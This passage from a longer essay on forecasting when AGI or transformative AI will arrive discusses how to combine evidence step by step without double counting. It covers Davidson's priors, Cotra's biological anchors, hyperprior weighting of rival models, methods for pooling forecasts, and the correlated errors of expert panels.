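Failing to take earlier steps into account can also make a forecast too low. Davidson imagines Alex, who gives even odds to two theories about a button: either each press has a 50 percent chance of making a sound, or the button never makes one. The chance that the first two presses both make a sound is 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/8. Taken one press at a time, the first press has a 1/4 chance of making a sound. If Alex gives the second press 1/4 as well, the chance of two sounds is 1/16. But a sound on the first press would prove that the button works, so the second press should get 1/2, and 1/4 × 1/2 is again 1/8. Anyone willing to bet at both 1/8 and 1/16 could end up with bets that are certain to lose money.

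A forecaster who adds evidence in steps also has to carry the whole distribution from each step to the next, because a headline figure doesn't show how firmly they hold it. Under the elapsed-time formula, that firmness determines how far further failures lower the estimate.

### The case for going strand by strand

A written chain of updates lets other people see where they disagree. If one forecaster ends at 34 percent and another at 58, they may find by comparing steps that they share a prior and agree about the capability trend, and disagree only about how often AI would speed up engineers this much in a world where transformative AI is still far off. That question is still hard, but it is much narrower than when transformative AI will arrive.

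Nick Beckstead, then at a grant-maker called the Future Fund, published a forecast in 2022 without such a chain. It gave AGI a 20 percent chance by 2043 and 60 percent by 2100. Beckstead took a prior like Davidson's as one starting point, added views on hardware, algorithms, the brain and recent progress, and described the result as a blend of "a number of intuitive models". Readers therefore cannot tell how much each strand changed the probability. Beckstead spread the probability over the century in a shape like a trapezoid, with about twice as much weight on the years at the beginning as on those at the end. Beckstead could describe assumptions that would produce this shape, but endorsed the shape more strongly than the assumptions.

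The Future Fund offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved its 20 percent estimate down to 10 or up to 45. When asked in the announcement what might change its views, the fund answered "We don't know", then described the sort of argument it liked. It gave no weights for the considerations behind the estimate, so a contestant who refuted one of them couldn't tell how far the estimate should move. Beckstead was quite open about all this. A blended judgement may still be a good one, but it is very hard for anybody else to correct.

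Even when the steps are written down, the assumptions need to be easy to find. *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson's review of Davidson's report, opens with this problem. In an ideal mathematical paper, Hanson writes, the introduction makes the assumptions and conclusions clear, so a reader who trusts the authors can skip the rest. In other papers, the key assumptions are scattered and the reader has to search for them. A chain of updates is most useful if the prior, the ratios and the reasons for them fit on a page or two.

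The other main argument is that the order in which people consider the evidence can affect their judgment, even though it makes no difference to the mathematics. Someone who has just watched an AI do their job in ten minutes will struggle to think calmly about how often scientific fields achieve their most ambitious goals. It seems wise to settle that question first, as Davidson does by fixing the outside view before making any adjustments.

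A forecaster can take this precaution further by writing down how each possible result would change the forecast before looking at the evidence. In the invented example, a fast capability trend raises the forecast from 8 to 26 percent, so the absence of one has to lower it. Of the 7,520 futures without the fast trend, 160 have transformative AI, or about 2 percent. A forecaster who would have stayed at 8 percent after seeing a slow trend can't consistently move to 26 percent after seeing a fast one.

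Davidson's move from reference classes to the growth of AI research is a good model for handling overlap. The reference classes already reflect the growth of a typical field, so Davidson changed the estimate only for growth beyond that, as the last term in Bayes' rule requires.

Keeping the outside view separate from other evidence is harder than it looks, however. Davidson excluded even the modest observation, in 2021, that AGI wouldn't arrive before 2023, but he concedes that the same restriction strictly ruled out the image-recognition result behind the computation trials. Reviewers suggested further reference classes, including the growth of the world economy and the gradual automation of work. A forecaster who used those would be putting economic history into the prior, and could not then add it again as a separate strand.

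### How Davidson would add further evidence

Davidson names four kinds of evidence that should move a forecaster away from the prior and gives the direction of each shift, but doesn't give likelihood ratios.

- *The gap between current AI and AGI.* In 2021 AI was nowhere near human performance at running a company, writing a novel, conducting scientific research or being a good parent. Davidson thought this should lower the chance of AGI in the next few years. How much, and for how long, depends on how wide the gap is, how fast it is closing, how steady progress will be, and how sure the forecaster is about all three.
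- *Expert surveys.* These gave AGI a higher chance in the coming decades than Davidson's model did. The more a forecaster trusts the experts, the further they should move towards the surveys.
- *Other forecasting models.* Cotra's comparison with the brain also gave somewhat higher probabilities, and anyone it convinces should move towards it.
- *Economic trends.* These could go either way. Output per person in the United States has grown at a strikingly steady rate for 150 years, which counts against a sudden acceleration. But several models fitted to the much longer history of world output predict that growth will speed up a great deal this century.

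The list is five years old, and its first item shows that a strand's effect on a forecast can reverse. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly right, AI now does some of the research that improves AI. The questions about the gap are the same as in 2021, but the answers, which lowered a forecast then, may now raise it.

Applying the items Davidson lists one after another would count a lot of evidence twice. Experts who answer surveys already know how capable AI is, and many of them will have read the forecasting models. Some of Cotra's work is also already included in Davidson's central estimate of 8 percent. Davidson took the forecasts of computing prices and spending from a draft of Cotra's report, and a quarter of the estimate's initial weight rests on comparisons with the brain or with evolution. A forecaster who wants to add Cotra's model as new evidence would do better to start from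 Davidson's calendar-year figure of 4 percent, which uses neither those forecasts nor those comparisons.

The 8 percent also accounts for the failure to build AGI between 1956 and 2020. Lowering it because "people have been trying for decades" would count that failure twice.

In 2021, some readers were confident from the state of AI research that nobody would build AGI within five years. Davidson suggested that they add this outside information to the model by assuming that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.0 to 4.6 percent. Readers who thought the evidence ruled out AGI for longer could use a later year.

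Those two figures imply that the model had put about 3.6 percentage points on the years 2021 to 2025. Removing these leaves 4.4, and dividing by the 96.4 percent chance of reaching 2026 without AGI gives 4.6 percent. This update accounts for only part of the evidence from AI's weakness in 2021, which was also evidence about whether AGI would arrive in 2026 or 2027. To use the rest, the reader would have to ask how much that weakness should change the forecast for later years, given that AGI hasn't arrived by 2025. Applying a second full discount for "AI is still weak" would again be double counting.

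By late 2026, anyone who accepts Davidson's definition and doesn't think AGI is already here can treat the absence of AGI up to 2025 as an observation rather than an assumption. For them, 4.6 percent is the more sensible starting point.

### The case for judging everything together

Sometimes one strand of evidence is so strong that working out a prior first is a waste of time. Davidson gives the example of predicting the next iPhone's release date. If Apple has already announced the date, there is no reason to begin by studying the intervals between past releases. The announcement might have a likelihood ratio of 10,000, which would move someone who started at 1 percent to 99 percent and someone who started at 20 percent to 99.96 percent, so there would be little point in arguing about the prior. Davidson accepts that when the evidence left out of the prior is this reliable, it may be more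 practical to go straight to an overall view.

The same applies when people can measure their progress. Davidson mentions the number of transistors on a chip and American output per person, both of which grew so steadily that extrapolating the trend worked better than any argument from reference classes. Some projects also have obvious precursors. We can rule out a large civilisation on Mars in the next few years because nobody has begun the work that must come first.

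Whether AI has such a measure is disputed. Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons in effect assume that it does. The evidence so far is less decisive than an announced release date, so the prior still matters a great deal. If all the current evidence together had a likelihood ratio of 6, as in the invented example, priors of 4, 8 and 15 percent would become 20, 34 and 51 percent.

A more general argument for joint judgement is that new evidence can change what older evidence means. Suppose an AI scores very well on a test, and the forecaster raises the probability of transformative AI. A month later, the forecaster learns that the answers were in the AI's training data. Together, the two facts support a smaller increase than the score alone seemed to. New evidence can also strengthen old evidence. A fast capability trend on tidy software problems is modest evidence to someone who doubts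 that such skills carry over to messy work. If a later experiment showed that they do, the trend would matter far more, and the two findings together could justify a larger update than the product of their separate likelihood ratios. Bayes' rule covers all these cases, but a forecaster who has written "capability trend: ×4" and moved on may not think to go back and revise it.

Evidence that sets an upper limit also causes trouble for step-by-step forecasters. In one of Davidson's examples, a forecaster knows that AGI will take more than 10^20 computing operations and is 90 percent sure it will take no more than 10^40. Each tenfold increase counts as one trial. If the forecaster chooses the first-trial probability so that the elapsed-time formula satisfies both conditions, the formula gives a better than even chance of AGI by 10^23 operations, three steps into a range of twenty. This happens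 because the formula has a long tail, and leaving only 10 percent beyond 10^40 requires putting most of the probability at the beginning.

Davidson concludes that the formula is the wrong tool when there is an upper limit, and prefers to spread the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude, which gives about 14 percent by 10^23. But the mistake was to force later evidence into the settings of the prior, not to add the evidence in that order. The forecaster could have kept a low first-trial probability, which makes the curve almost flat over twenty trials, and then moved probability from above the limit to below it, with a result close to Davidson's even spread.

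In April 2020, David Roodman reviewed Cotra's report, which had estimated how much computation transformative AI needs in several ways and averaged the resulting distributions. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a forum post, quotes his objection that all of these frameworks are in principle measuring the same quantity. Roodman argued that the forecaster should therefore multiply the distributions point by point and rescale the result, as one would with several uncertain measurements of a single length.

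Averaging the frameworks' distributions and multiplying them can give very different answers. Suppose one framework centres on 10^28 operations and another on 10^36, each with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Averaging produces two humps with almost nothing between them. Multiplying produces a single hump at 10^32, which is extremely unlikely under either framework. Roodman admitted that this was weird, and explained that 10^32 is the least unlikely value given both measurements. He valued the habit of asking how the frameworks could be reconciled more than the mechanical calculation, and ended up favouring a single model that combined parts of several frameworks. In that model, training one AI system corresponds to an animal's lifetime of learning, and researchers' search for better designs corresponds to evolution.

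Several commenters on the post thought Roodman had misread the frameworks. One said that Cotra was estimating the chance that the first transformative AI would look like A, the chance that it would look like B, and so on. Because A and B can't both be right, there is nothing to reconcile and multiplying them makes no sense. Multiplication would be correct for separate sources of information about one quantity. Another commenter noted that Cotra used the computation in evolution as a soft upper limit, never as a best guess.

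The commenters seem to be right about Cotra's model, and their distinction is useful well beyond it. It makes sense to average rival hypotheses, with weights that change as evidence comes in, and to multiply separate pieces of evidence after allowing for overlap. Roodman's habit of trying to reconcile frameworks is still good, because a wide gap between two of them often means that somebody has left something out.

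Even with true sources of information, multiplying forecasts gives the wrong answer, because each forecast already contains a prior. Suppose two people both start at 8 percent. One sees only the capability trend, the other sees only the coding speed-up, and both arrive at 26 percent. Multiplying their forecasts and rescaling counts the sceptical prior twice and gives 11 percent, even though both people saw evidence for a higher number. Dividing the prior out once gives 58 percent, and allowing for the overlap between the strands lowers this to 34 percent.

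### A procedure that uses both

Adding evidence one strand at a time makes a forecast easier for people to see and correct, but forecasters need to judge overlapping strands together. They can get most of the benefit of both methods by grouping the strands that overlap, judging each group as a whole, and adding the groups one at a time.

A forecaster can start by diagramming how the strands depend on each other, with an arrow wherever one thing helps to cause another. More computing power, for example, produces more capable AI, which speeds up coding and brings in revenue. Faster coding then leads to more capable AI, which creates a loop, so it helps to put dates on the arrows. Strands that share a cause, or lie along the same chain of arrows, belong together.

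This suggests sorting the strands in this report into three groups. Elapsed time, the growth of research effort and economic history can all go into the prior. The growth of computation belongs with brain comparisons, because those comparisons produce a date only when combined with a forecast of computing power. Capability trends, the speed-up of AI research and revenue form the last group, because they all reflect how good current AI is.

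Expert judgement doesn't fit into any of these, because experts have already taken most of the other strands into account. Epoch AI similarly treats forecasts from models as roughly "prior-forming" and the judgements of forecasters as roughly "posterior-forming". It is therefore better to compare an expert's final forecast with the result than to use it as one more ratio to multiply by.

Next, the forecaster should update on one group at a time, asking how much more probable the group's evidence as a whole is if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. If that ratio is too hard to estimate directly, it helps to find its lower and upper limits. In the invented example, the ratio for the pair would be 4 if the coding speed-up added nothing and 16 if it were fully independent, so the forecast has to lie between 26 and 58 percent. These limits hold only if the second strand neither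 undermines nor amplifies the first. If a decision would be the same at both limits, there is no need to estimate the overlap more precisely. For the next group, the forecaster asks the same question but takes the earlier groups' evidence as known.

Several signs suggest that some evidence has gone in twice:

- Correcting one number, such as the growth of training computation, would force the forecaster to revise two or more of the ratios.
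- The forecast rises when the forecaster splits one strand into several, for instance by replacing "AI does well on tests" with five separate tests.
- The answer changes when the forecaster adds the strands in a different order.
- Something that helped to set the prior, such as the decades without AGI, comes back later as new evidence.
- A survey or a forecasting site has its own ratio, alongside the trends its participants were looking at.
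- Many moderate ratios multiply to near certainty, and the forecaster wouldn't bet at anything like those odds.

The last step is to compare the result with a direct overall judgement, preferably one that the forecaster wrote down before doing the arithmetic. This comparison is worthwhile because staged estimates can come out too low when the forecaster overlooks how one success makes the next more likely. If an outcome requires six things to happen and a forecaster gives each a 50 percent chance, the product is under 2 percent. But if the first success makes the rest more likely, so that each of the five later steps deserves 80 percent, the product is 16 percent. People call the first answer an example of the "multiple stage fallacy". *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* describes a survey in which 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests,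 assessed the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's staged estimate of the risk from AI. The survey included an extra question about this fallacy.

When the two figures disagree, it is more useful to express the gap as a ratio of odds and look for a step that could account for it than to split the difference, which would hide the reason. If the steps give 58 percent and the direct judgement is 30 percent, for example, the odds differ by a factor of about 3.2. Counting the coding speed-up at 4 instead of 1.5 would inflate the odds by a factor of 2.7, which would explain most of the gap. If no step can account for it, the direct judgement may rest on evidence the forecaster hasn't written down, or the forecaster may just not have updated it when the evidence changed. Agreement between the figures is only mildly reassuring, since both come from the same person looking at the same evidence.

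## Weighting rival models and rival forecasters

Someone forecasting AGI today can draw on several published models and many forecasts by other people. The predicted dates differ widely, so the forecaster has to decide how much to rely on each source.

Forecasters can either build a single model that uses all the evidence, as the grouping procedure does, or leave the existing models as they are, weight each by how likely it is to be right, and average their forecasts. Averaging is much quicker, but it doesn't combine the evidence. In the invented example, two people each saw a different strand and both reached 26 percent. Their average is also 26 percent, although the two strands together support 34 percent.

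Averaging therefore suits rival hypotheses, such as those in the dispute over Roodman's review. The weights are then probabilities, so they should change with the evidence like any other probability.

### Revising the weights

Davidson puts a hyperprior over rival models. This is a set of initial weights, which the forecaster revises according to how well each model predicted the evidence. There are four steps:

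1. Give each model a weight for how plausible it is, ignoring the evidence that the next step will use.
2. Find the probability that each model gave to what actually happened.
3. Multiply each weight by that probability, then rescale the weights to add up to 100 percent.
4. Use the new weights to average the models' forecasts of what happens next.

Suppose two models start with equal weights, and AGI has not arrived. The first model had assigned a 50 percent chance to AGI not arriving by now, and the second had assigned 25 percent. Multiplying each model's weight by the chance it assigned gives 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25 and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, which rescale to new weights of 67 and 33 percent. If the first model now gives AGI a 4 percent chance in the next ten years and the second gives it 20 percent, the combined forecast is 9 percent, compared with 12 percent under the original weights.

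The first step is easy to get wrong. If someone gives a model a low initial weight because it implies that AGI should already exist, the third step counts that failed prediction against the model a second time.

The weights have to be revised, because fixed weights can produce contradictory forecasts. Davidson initially thought that revising them was optional, and that fixed weights might even be better. In the button example, Alex gives a 50 percent chance that the button never makes a sound and a 50 percent chance that it works on about half of all presses. The chance of silence through the first three presses must therefore be at least 50 percent. But if Alex never revises the weights, every press has a 25 percent chance of making a sound, so the chance of three silent presses is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42 percent. That implies a 58 percent chance of a sound in the first three presses,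 which contradicts the 50 percent chance that the button ever makes a sound.

Revising the weights after each press removes the contradiction. The probability that the button works falls from 1/2 to 1/3 after one silent press, and to 1/5 after two. If the earlier presses were silent, the chance of a sound is 1/4 on the first press, 1/6 on the second and 1/10 on the third. The chance that all three are silent is 3/4 × 5/6 × 9/10, or 56 percent. Alex gets the same figure by averaging the chances of three silent presses under the two theories.

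Each year without AGI counts as a failed trial. One of Davidson's examples gives equal initial weights to three versions of the calendar-year model, which differ only in their first-trial probability. The table shows how 64 years without AGI change the weights.

| First-trial probability | Chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 | Weight in 1956 | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
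| 1/10 | 12% | 33% | 7.4% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 33% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 94% | 33% | 56% | 1.5% |

The original weights give a 9.5 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and the revised weights give 5.4 percent. Nearly all of the drop comes from the first version, which made AGI by 2020 very likely. Without that version, revising the weights lowers the forecast only from 5.2 to 4.4 percent. Revising the weights also has little effect on models that start counting in 2000, because those models include few failures.

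Failure now lowers the forecast in two ways, by reducing the yearly chance of success within each model and by moving weight towards the more sceptical models. This isn't double counting, because the chance of success if a model is right is a separate question from whether that model is right. But Davidson chose the number of virtual successes to make the total response to failure look reasonable, and the hyperprior makes that response slightly larger. Raising the number of virtual successes by about 0.2 restores the original response.

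The method is easy to apply here because every model gives a probability for the same event. But Davidson's model doesn't predict how long a software task AI should be able to complete by 2026, so a forecaster can't use time horizons to score it directly against a model that does. They would have to judge how likely today's time horizons would be if Davidson's assumptions were true, and people will disagree about that.

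### The possibility that AGI is impossible

In every version of the elapsed-time formula, AGI arrives eventually if effort keeps growing. Davidson therefore adds a rival hypothesis that no amount of effort will ever produce AGI, and gives it an initial weight of 10 percent in the central estimate and 20 percent in the most sceptical one.

Each year without AGI raises the weight on the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, because continued failure is certain if that hypothesis is true. The weight rises more when the rival model has a higher first-trial probability. Against a model with a first-trial probability of 1/300, an initial weight of 20 percent on impossibility grows to 23 percent by 2020, and including the hypothesis lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2 to 3.2 percent. Against a first-trial probability of 1/10, the same initial weight grows to 67 percent, and the chance drops from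 18 to 5.9 percent.

It would be odd to conclude from 64 years of failure that AGI is probably impossible. Davidson takes this as a strong reason to choose a first-trial probability below 1/20, and a weak reason to go below 1/100.

The weight on "impossible" matters more for distant dates. A forecaster who gives 23 percent to "impossible" can't give AGI more than a 77 percent chance by any year. That weight also doesn't cover every way AGI might never be built. People might permanently ban it, for example, and past failures to build AGI are no evidence that they will.

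### Biological anchors as a weighted mixture

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) weighted rival hypotheses about a single unknown quantity, mostly by judgement. Cotra's model dominated discussion of AI timelines for several years, though according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* its central date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. The model is still the clearest example of how to combine such hypotheses.

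*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* divides the model into two parts. The first estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system using 2020 methods. The second estimates when someone could obtain that much computation.

For the first part, Cotra puts the human brain at about 10^15 operations per second and assumes that a transformative system would need about ten times as many. For several of the hypotheses, the computation needed for training is then:

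*training computation = F × H × K × P^α*

*F* is the number of operations the system performs per second of experience. *H*, the "effective horizon", is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the system has done well. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. *K* and α, which come from experiments on existing systems, determine how many training examples a network of a given size needs. Cotra was most uncertain about *H*. A customer-service system might learn from feedback on each sentence, while a system that must learn to pick up new skills as people do might need months of experience for each example.

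Cotra considered six biological hypotheses, or "anchors", and a seventh possibility that all of them are too low.

| Hypothesis | What it assumes about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes roughly 1,000 times the computation a human brain performs by the age of 32, which is about 10^24 operations | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A network on the scale of the brain can learn from feedback that comes within seconds or minutes | 20% |
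| Genome | The system needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but each example takes a year or more of experience | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | A network on the scale of the brain needs hours or days of experience per example | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same network needs months or years per example | 15% |
| Evolution | It takes about as much computation as all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, about 10^41 operations | 10% |
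| None of these | It takes more than the evolution hypothesis predicts | 10% |

The median requirement for the three network hypotheses runs from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations.

Cotra set these weights by starting with the hypothesis that required the most computation and working down. AI had already matched animals at tasks such as recognising objects, using far less computation than evolution did, so Cotra gave a 90 percent chance that the amount in the evolution hypothesis, or less, would be enough. The long-horizon network seemed a cautious default, and Cotra gave an 80 percent chance that it or something requiring less computation would work. Of that 80 percent, 35 points went to the three hypotheses requiring the least computation, and most of the rest went to the medium horizon. Cotra said that these choices depended on intuitions that vary between people, and could see how someone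 might put the 80 percent figure closer to a third.

One step in Cotra's forecast resembles a hyperprior update. By 2020 the largest training run, for the StarCraft-playing AI AlphaStar, had used about 10^23 operations. If that had been enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30 percent of the lifetime hypothesis's probability, 10 percent of the short-horizon network's and under 5 percent of the others'. Cotra considered these losses when choosing the weights, but didn't calculate the revision by formula.

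The second part converts the computing requirement into a date. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three years. Cotra also expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached about 1 percent of a large country's output.

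Suppose, as a simplification, that training needed 10^33 operations in 2020, which would have cost $10 quadrillion. If the price per operation and the number of operations needed each halve every two and a half years, the cost of training halves every 15 months. If the amount somebody is willing to spend also doubles every 24 months, it reaches the cost of training in about 2040, at around $170 billion.

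A computing requirement a thousand times larger would add only about eight years while spending kept doubling, or 12 or 13 years once spending hit its ceiling. Exponential growth therefore turns large disagreements about computation into much smaller disagreements about dates, though it makes the dates depend heavily on the growth continuing.

For each year, the model multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the chance that its requirement is affordable by then, and adds up the results. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if the requirement was above the evolution hypothesis, so the 10 percent weight on that possibility adds nothing before 2100.

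People can agree with a model's inputs and still not trust its output. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked forecasters about several quantities that Cotra had used in her model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* ran their answers through the model, which gave earlier dates than the forecasters themselves did. The forecasters evidently gave some weight to considerations outside the model.

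### Is biology relevant at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, attacked the whole approach in 2021. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison with the brain in 1988 and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Computers reached the predicted speed two years early, but human-level AI didn't follow.

Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computation matters only if AI turns computation into intelligence about as efficiently as the brain does, and that there is no reason to expect this. Researchers don't design AI the way evolution designed animals, just as aircraft don't fly by flapping their wings. He also argued that anyone who knew how to turn computation into AGI would know how to build it, and AGI would then be very close. He expected progress to come from unpredictable new methods rather than steady improvement in existing ones, and thought Cotra's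 dates were probably too late.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky objects that most of this criticism concerns assumptions about how AI will develop that Cotra explicitly did not make. He defends a more modest use of the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Even a poor comparison may help show which amounts of computation are probably too little and which are probably enough.

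The researcher Carl Shulman argued that hardware drives much of the progress in software, because people tend to find new methods once they have enough computing power to experiment with. If so, a forecast of computing power is also partly a forecast of new methods.

Cotra's hypotheses are also broader than their names suggest. A training run counts as a success for a hypothesis if it uses about as much computation as the hypothesis predicts, even if it resembles nothing in biology. A surprising new method that needed only 10^28 operations would therefore fit within the model. The real dispute is over whether biology helps to decide how much weight 10^28 should get compared with 10^38. Yudkowsky's objection is strong here, because those who replied to him defend the method as a way to set rough limits but give little support for the particular weights inside them. A forecaster can keep the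 second part of the model and replace the anchors with another estimate of the computation required, but would need some other basis for that estimate.

### Pooling people's forecasts

Pooling merges several probability forecasts into one with a fixed formula. The simplest formula is the arithmetic mean, also called linear pooling. If one person gives AGI a 5 percent chance by some date and another gives it 60 percent, the mean is 32.5 percent.

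The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The two forecasts correspond to odds of 1/19 and 3/2. Multiplying these and taking the square root gives 0.28, which is a probability of 22 percent. With unequal weights, the formula raises each forecaster's odds to the power of their weight before multiplying:

*pooled odds = (first odds)^(first weight) × (second odds)^(second weight) × …*

The geometric mean of odds responds much more strongly than the arithmetic mean to forecasts close to 0 or 100 percent. If the first person says 0.1 percent instead of 5, the arithmetic mean falls only to 30 percent, while the geometric mean of odds falls to about 4. If anyone says zero, the geometric result is zero, whatever the other forecasts are. It therefore works badly when some people enter 0 or 1 percent without much thought to mean "unlikely".

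Epoch AI combines models' forecasts with the arithmetic mean and people's forecasts with the geometric mean of odds. It argues that because each model rests on different assumptions, the chance of AGI is the sum of the models' forecasts, each multiplied by the chance that its assumptions are true. People already account for many assumptions in their final forecasts, so there is no need to suppose that exactly one person is right. For these forecasts, Epoch AI regards the geometric mean of odds as good practice.

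The two formulas also differ when new evidence arrives. Suppose both forecasters agree that a new finding has a 90 percent chance of appearing if AGI is coming by the date in question and a 15 percent chance if it isn't, a likelihood ratio of 6. Their forecasts rise from 5 and 60 percent to 24 and 90 percent. The geometric mean of odds gives 63 percent whether the pooling comes before or after the update. The arithmetic mean gives 74 percent if the pooling comes before the update and 57 percent if it comes after.

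This is the red-button problem again. The first forecaster gave the finding a 19 percent chance of appearing and the second gave it 60 percent, so once it appears, their weights should change from 50 percent each to 24 and 76 percent. The arithmetic mean with those weights is 74 percent, which removes the contradiction. Linear pooling is consistent as long as the weights change with the evidence, but geometric pooling can keep them fixed if all the forecasters agree on what the evidence means.

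Neither formula can give an answer outside the range of the original forecasts. That is reasonable if everyone has seen the same evidence, but too cautious if they have seen different parts of it. Some forecasters correct for this by "extremising", or pushing the pooled probability further from 50 percent. For AGI this could move the forecast in the wrong direction. The two people who each rose from 8 to 26 percent had both seen evidence for a higher number, but extremising their pooled 26 percent would lower it. The correction should push the forecast away from the prior that people shared, which in this example was 8 percent.

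The forecaster can pool full distributions by applying the formula to the cumulative probabilities for each year. Averaging the median years is not equivalent, and it is impossible when someone's median is "never".

Forecasters can also deserve different weights. The obvious reason to give someone more weight is a good record on similar questions, but track records don't clearly favour either subject experts or superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 tournament on 38 questions with answers known by mid-2025, and the two groups did about equally well overall. That supports giving them similar weights, at least on questions a few years ahead.

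### How Epoch AI weighted ten forecasts

Epoch AI asked eight of its staff to weight five models and five judgement-based forecasts. For each model, they estimated how likely its assumptions and method were to be essentially right. For each judgement-based forecast, they estimated how likely the person or group behind it was to be well calibrated on AGI, meaning that events given a 30 percent chance would happen about 30 percent of the time.

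The highest-rated judgement came from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with excellent records on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. Eight of its members had estimated when an AI would pass a demanding Turing test, in which it must pass for a person in the top 5 percent who can consult experts.

| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Median | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 47% | 2052 | 50% |
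| Davidson's model of elapsed time and effort | 11% | After 2100 | 28% |
| Model based on past jumps in economic growth | 8% | After 2100 | 16% |
| Model based on the rate of major AI discoveries | 8% | After 3000 | 3% |
| Model of when computers could simulate a whole human brain | 25% | 2064 | 3% |
| **Models, pooled by arithmetic mean** | **27%** | **2089** | |
| Samotsvety | 60% | 2043 | 40% |
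| Metaculus | 63% | 2039 | 23% |
| Cotra's personal forecast, 2022 | 60% | 2040 | 17% |
| Karnofsky's personal forecast | 44% | 2060 | 12% |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | 40% | 2059 | 8% |
| **Judgements, pooled by geometric mean of odds** | **57%** | **2045** | |

The staff disagreed widely about the weights behind these averages. One person gave Cotra's model 83 percent and Davidson's 8, while another gave them 14 and 43. Applying each person's weights to the same 2050 figures from the five models gives pooled chances of 41 and 16 percent, a more than twofold difference that comes entirely from how much they trust each model.

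For 2050, the choice of pooling formula seems to matter less than the weights, though Epoch AI warned that it can matter more. With the average weights, the models' published figures give 29 percent by the arithmetic mean and 24 percent by the geometric mean of odds. For the judgements, the two formulas give results within about a percentage point of each other because the forecasts are so similar.

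The 29 percent differs from the 27 percent in the table because Epoch AI fitted smooth curves to each forecast before pooling them. For 2030, the published result for the models is 8 percent, while the weighted average of the five original figures is about 6 percent. When a source gives only two or three points of a distribution, the curve fitted to them can noticeably change the pooled forecast.

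The judgements put AGI much earlier than the models do. Epoch AI suggests that people were relying on information or reasoning that none of the models contained, probably about recent progress in AI. That could be a good reason to prefer the judgements, but listing them in five separate rows may overstate their independence. Cotra's personal forecast uses an updated version of the biological anchors model. Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, called that model the biggest influence on his own timelines apart from trust in other people's views. The two forecasts together have 29 percent of the weight, and a mistake in the model could affect both.

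The forecasts are also for different milestones, from passing a hard Turing test to transforming the economy, but the pooled date is calculated as if they were the same. Epoch AI acknowledged this and advised readers not to take the results too literally.

### What a panel's median hides

Superforecasters and experts appear to agree closely in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel. The superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047, and the experts' was 2050. Both groups gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be comparable to that of electricity, and superforecasters gave 34 percent. For an impact on the scale of agriculture, experts gave 24 percent and superforecasters gave 23 percent.

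Agreement like this is impressive only if the groups reached it separately. Both can read the same test results, company announcements and published models, so they may also share the same mistakes. A standard formula shows how much that matters. If the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ, then averaging *n* forecasters is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

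On the panel, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first survey and the 2026 one. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as two independent forecasters. Nobody can measure the correlation for AGI dates before AGI arrives, but even a correlation of 0.1 would make them equivalent to fewer than ten. Adding more people who follow the same sources therefore helps very little, and looking for a few who rely on different ones makes more sense.

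A median also hides disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from differences between experts. For example, the experts gave a median probability of 60 percent that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the top quartile of experts gave 81 percent and the bottom quartile gave 30 percent.

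This split matters because new evidence can give a reason to trust one quartile more than the other. Suppose a forecaster gives the two quartiles equal weight and then learns that AI has solved one of these problems. That result alone would move the weights to 73 percent for the higher quartile and 27 percent for the lower, since 81 / (81 + 30) is 0.73. A solution long before 2040 would probably justify a larger shift. If every expert had said 60 percent, the same result would give no reason to trust one of them over another.

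The panel's AGI date has another problem, which comes from pooling conditional answers. Suppose one panellist is sure that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and gives a 70 percent chance that this happens by 2050. A second gives only a 20 percent chance of agreement before 2100 and, if it does happen by then, a 10 percent chance that it happens by 2050. Averaging their conditional answers gives 40 percent by 2050. But their overall chances of agreement by 2050 are 70 and 2 percent, which average 36 percent. Their chances of agreement before 2100 average 60 percent. The pooled chance by 2050, given agreement before 2100, is therefore 36/60, or 60 percent. The simple average was too low because it gave both panellists' dates equal weight, although the second thought agreement before 2100 unlikely. It is safer to pool the overall probabilities first and apply the condition afterwards.

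Small differences in wording can cause the same problem. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, in the survey of AI researchers that produced the 2047 and 2116 dates, also asked about the risk of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

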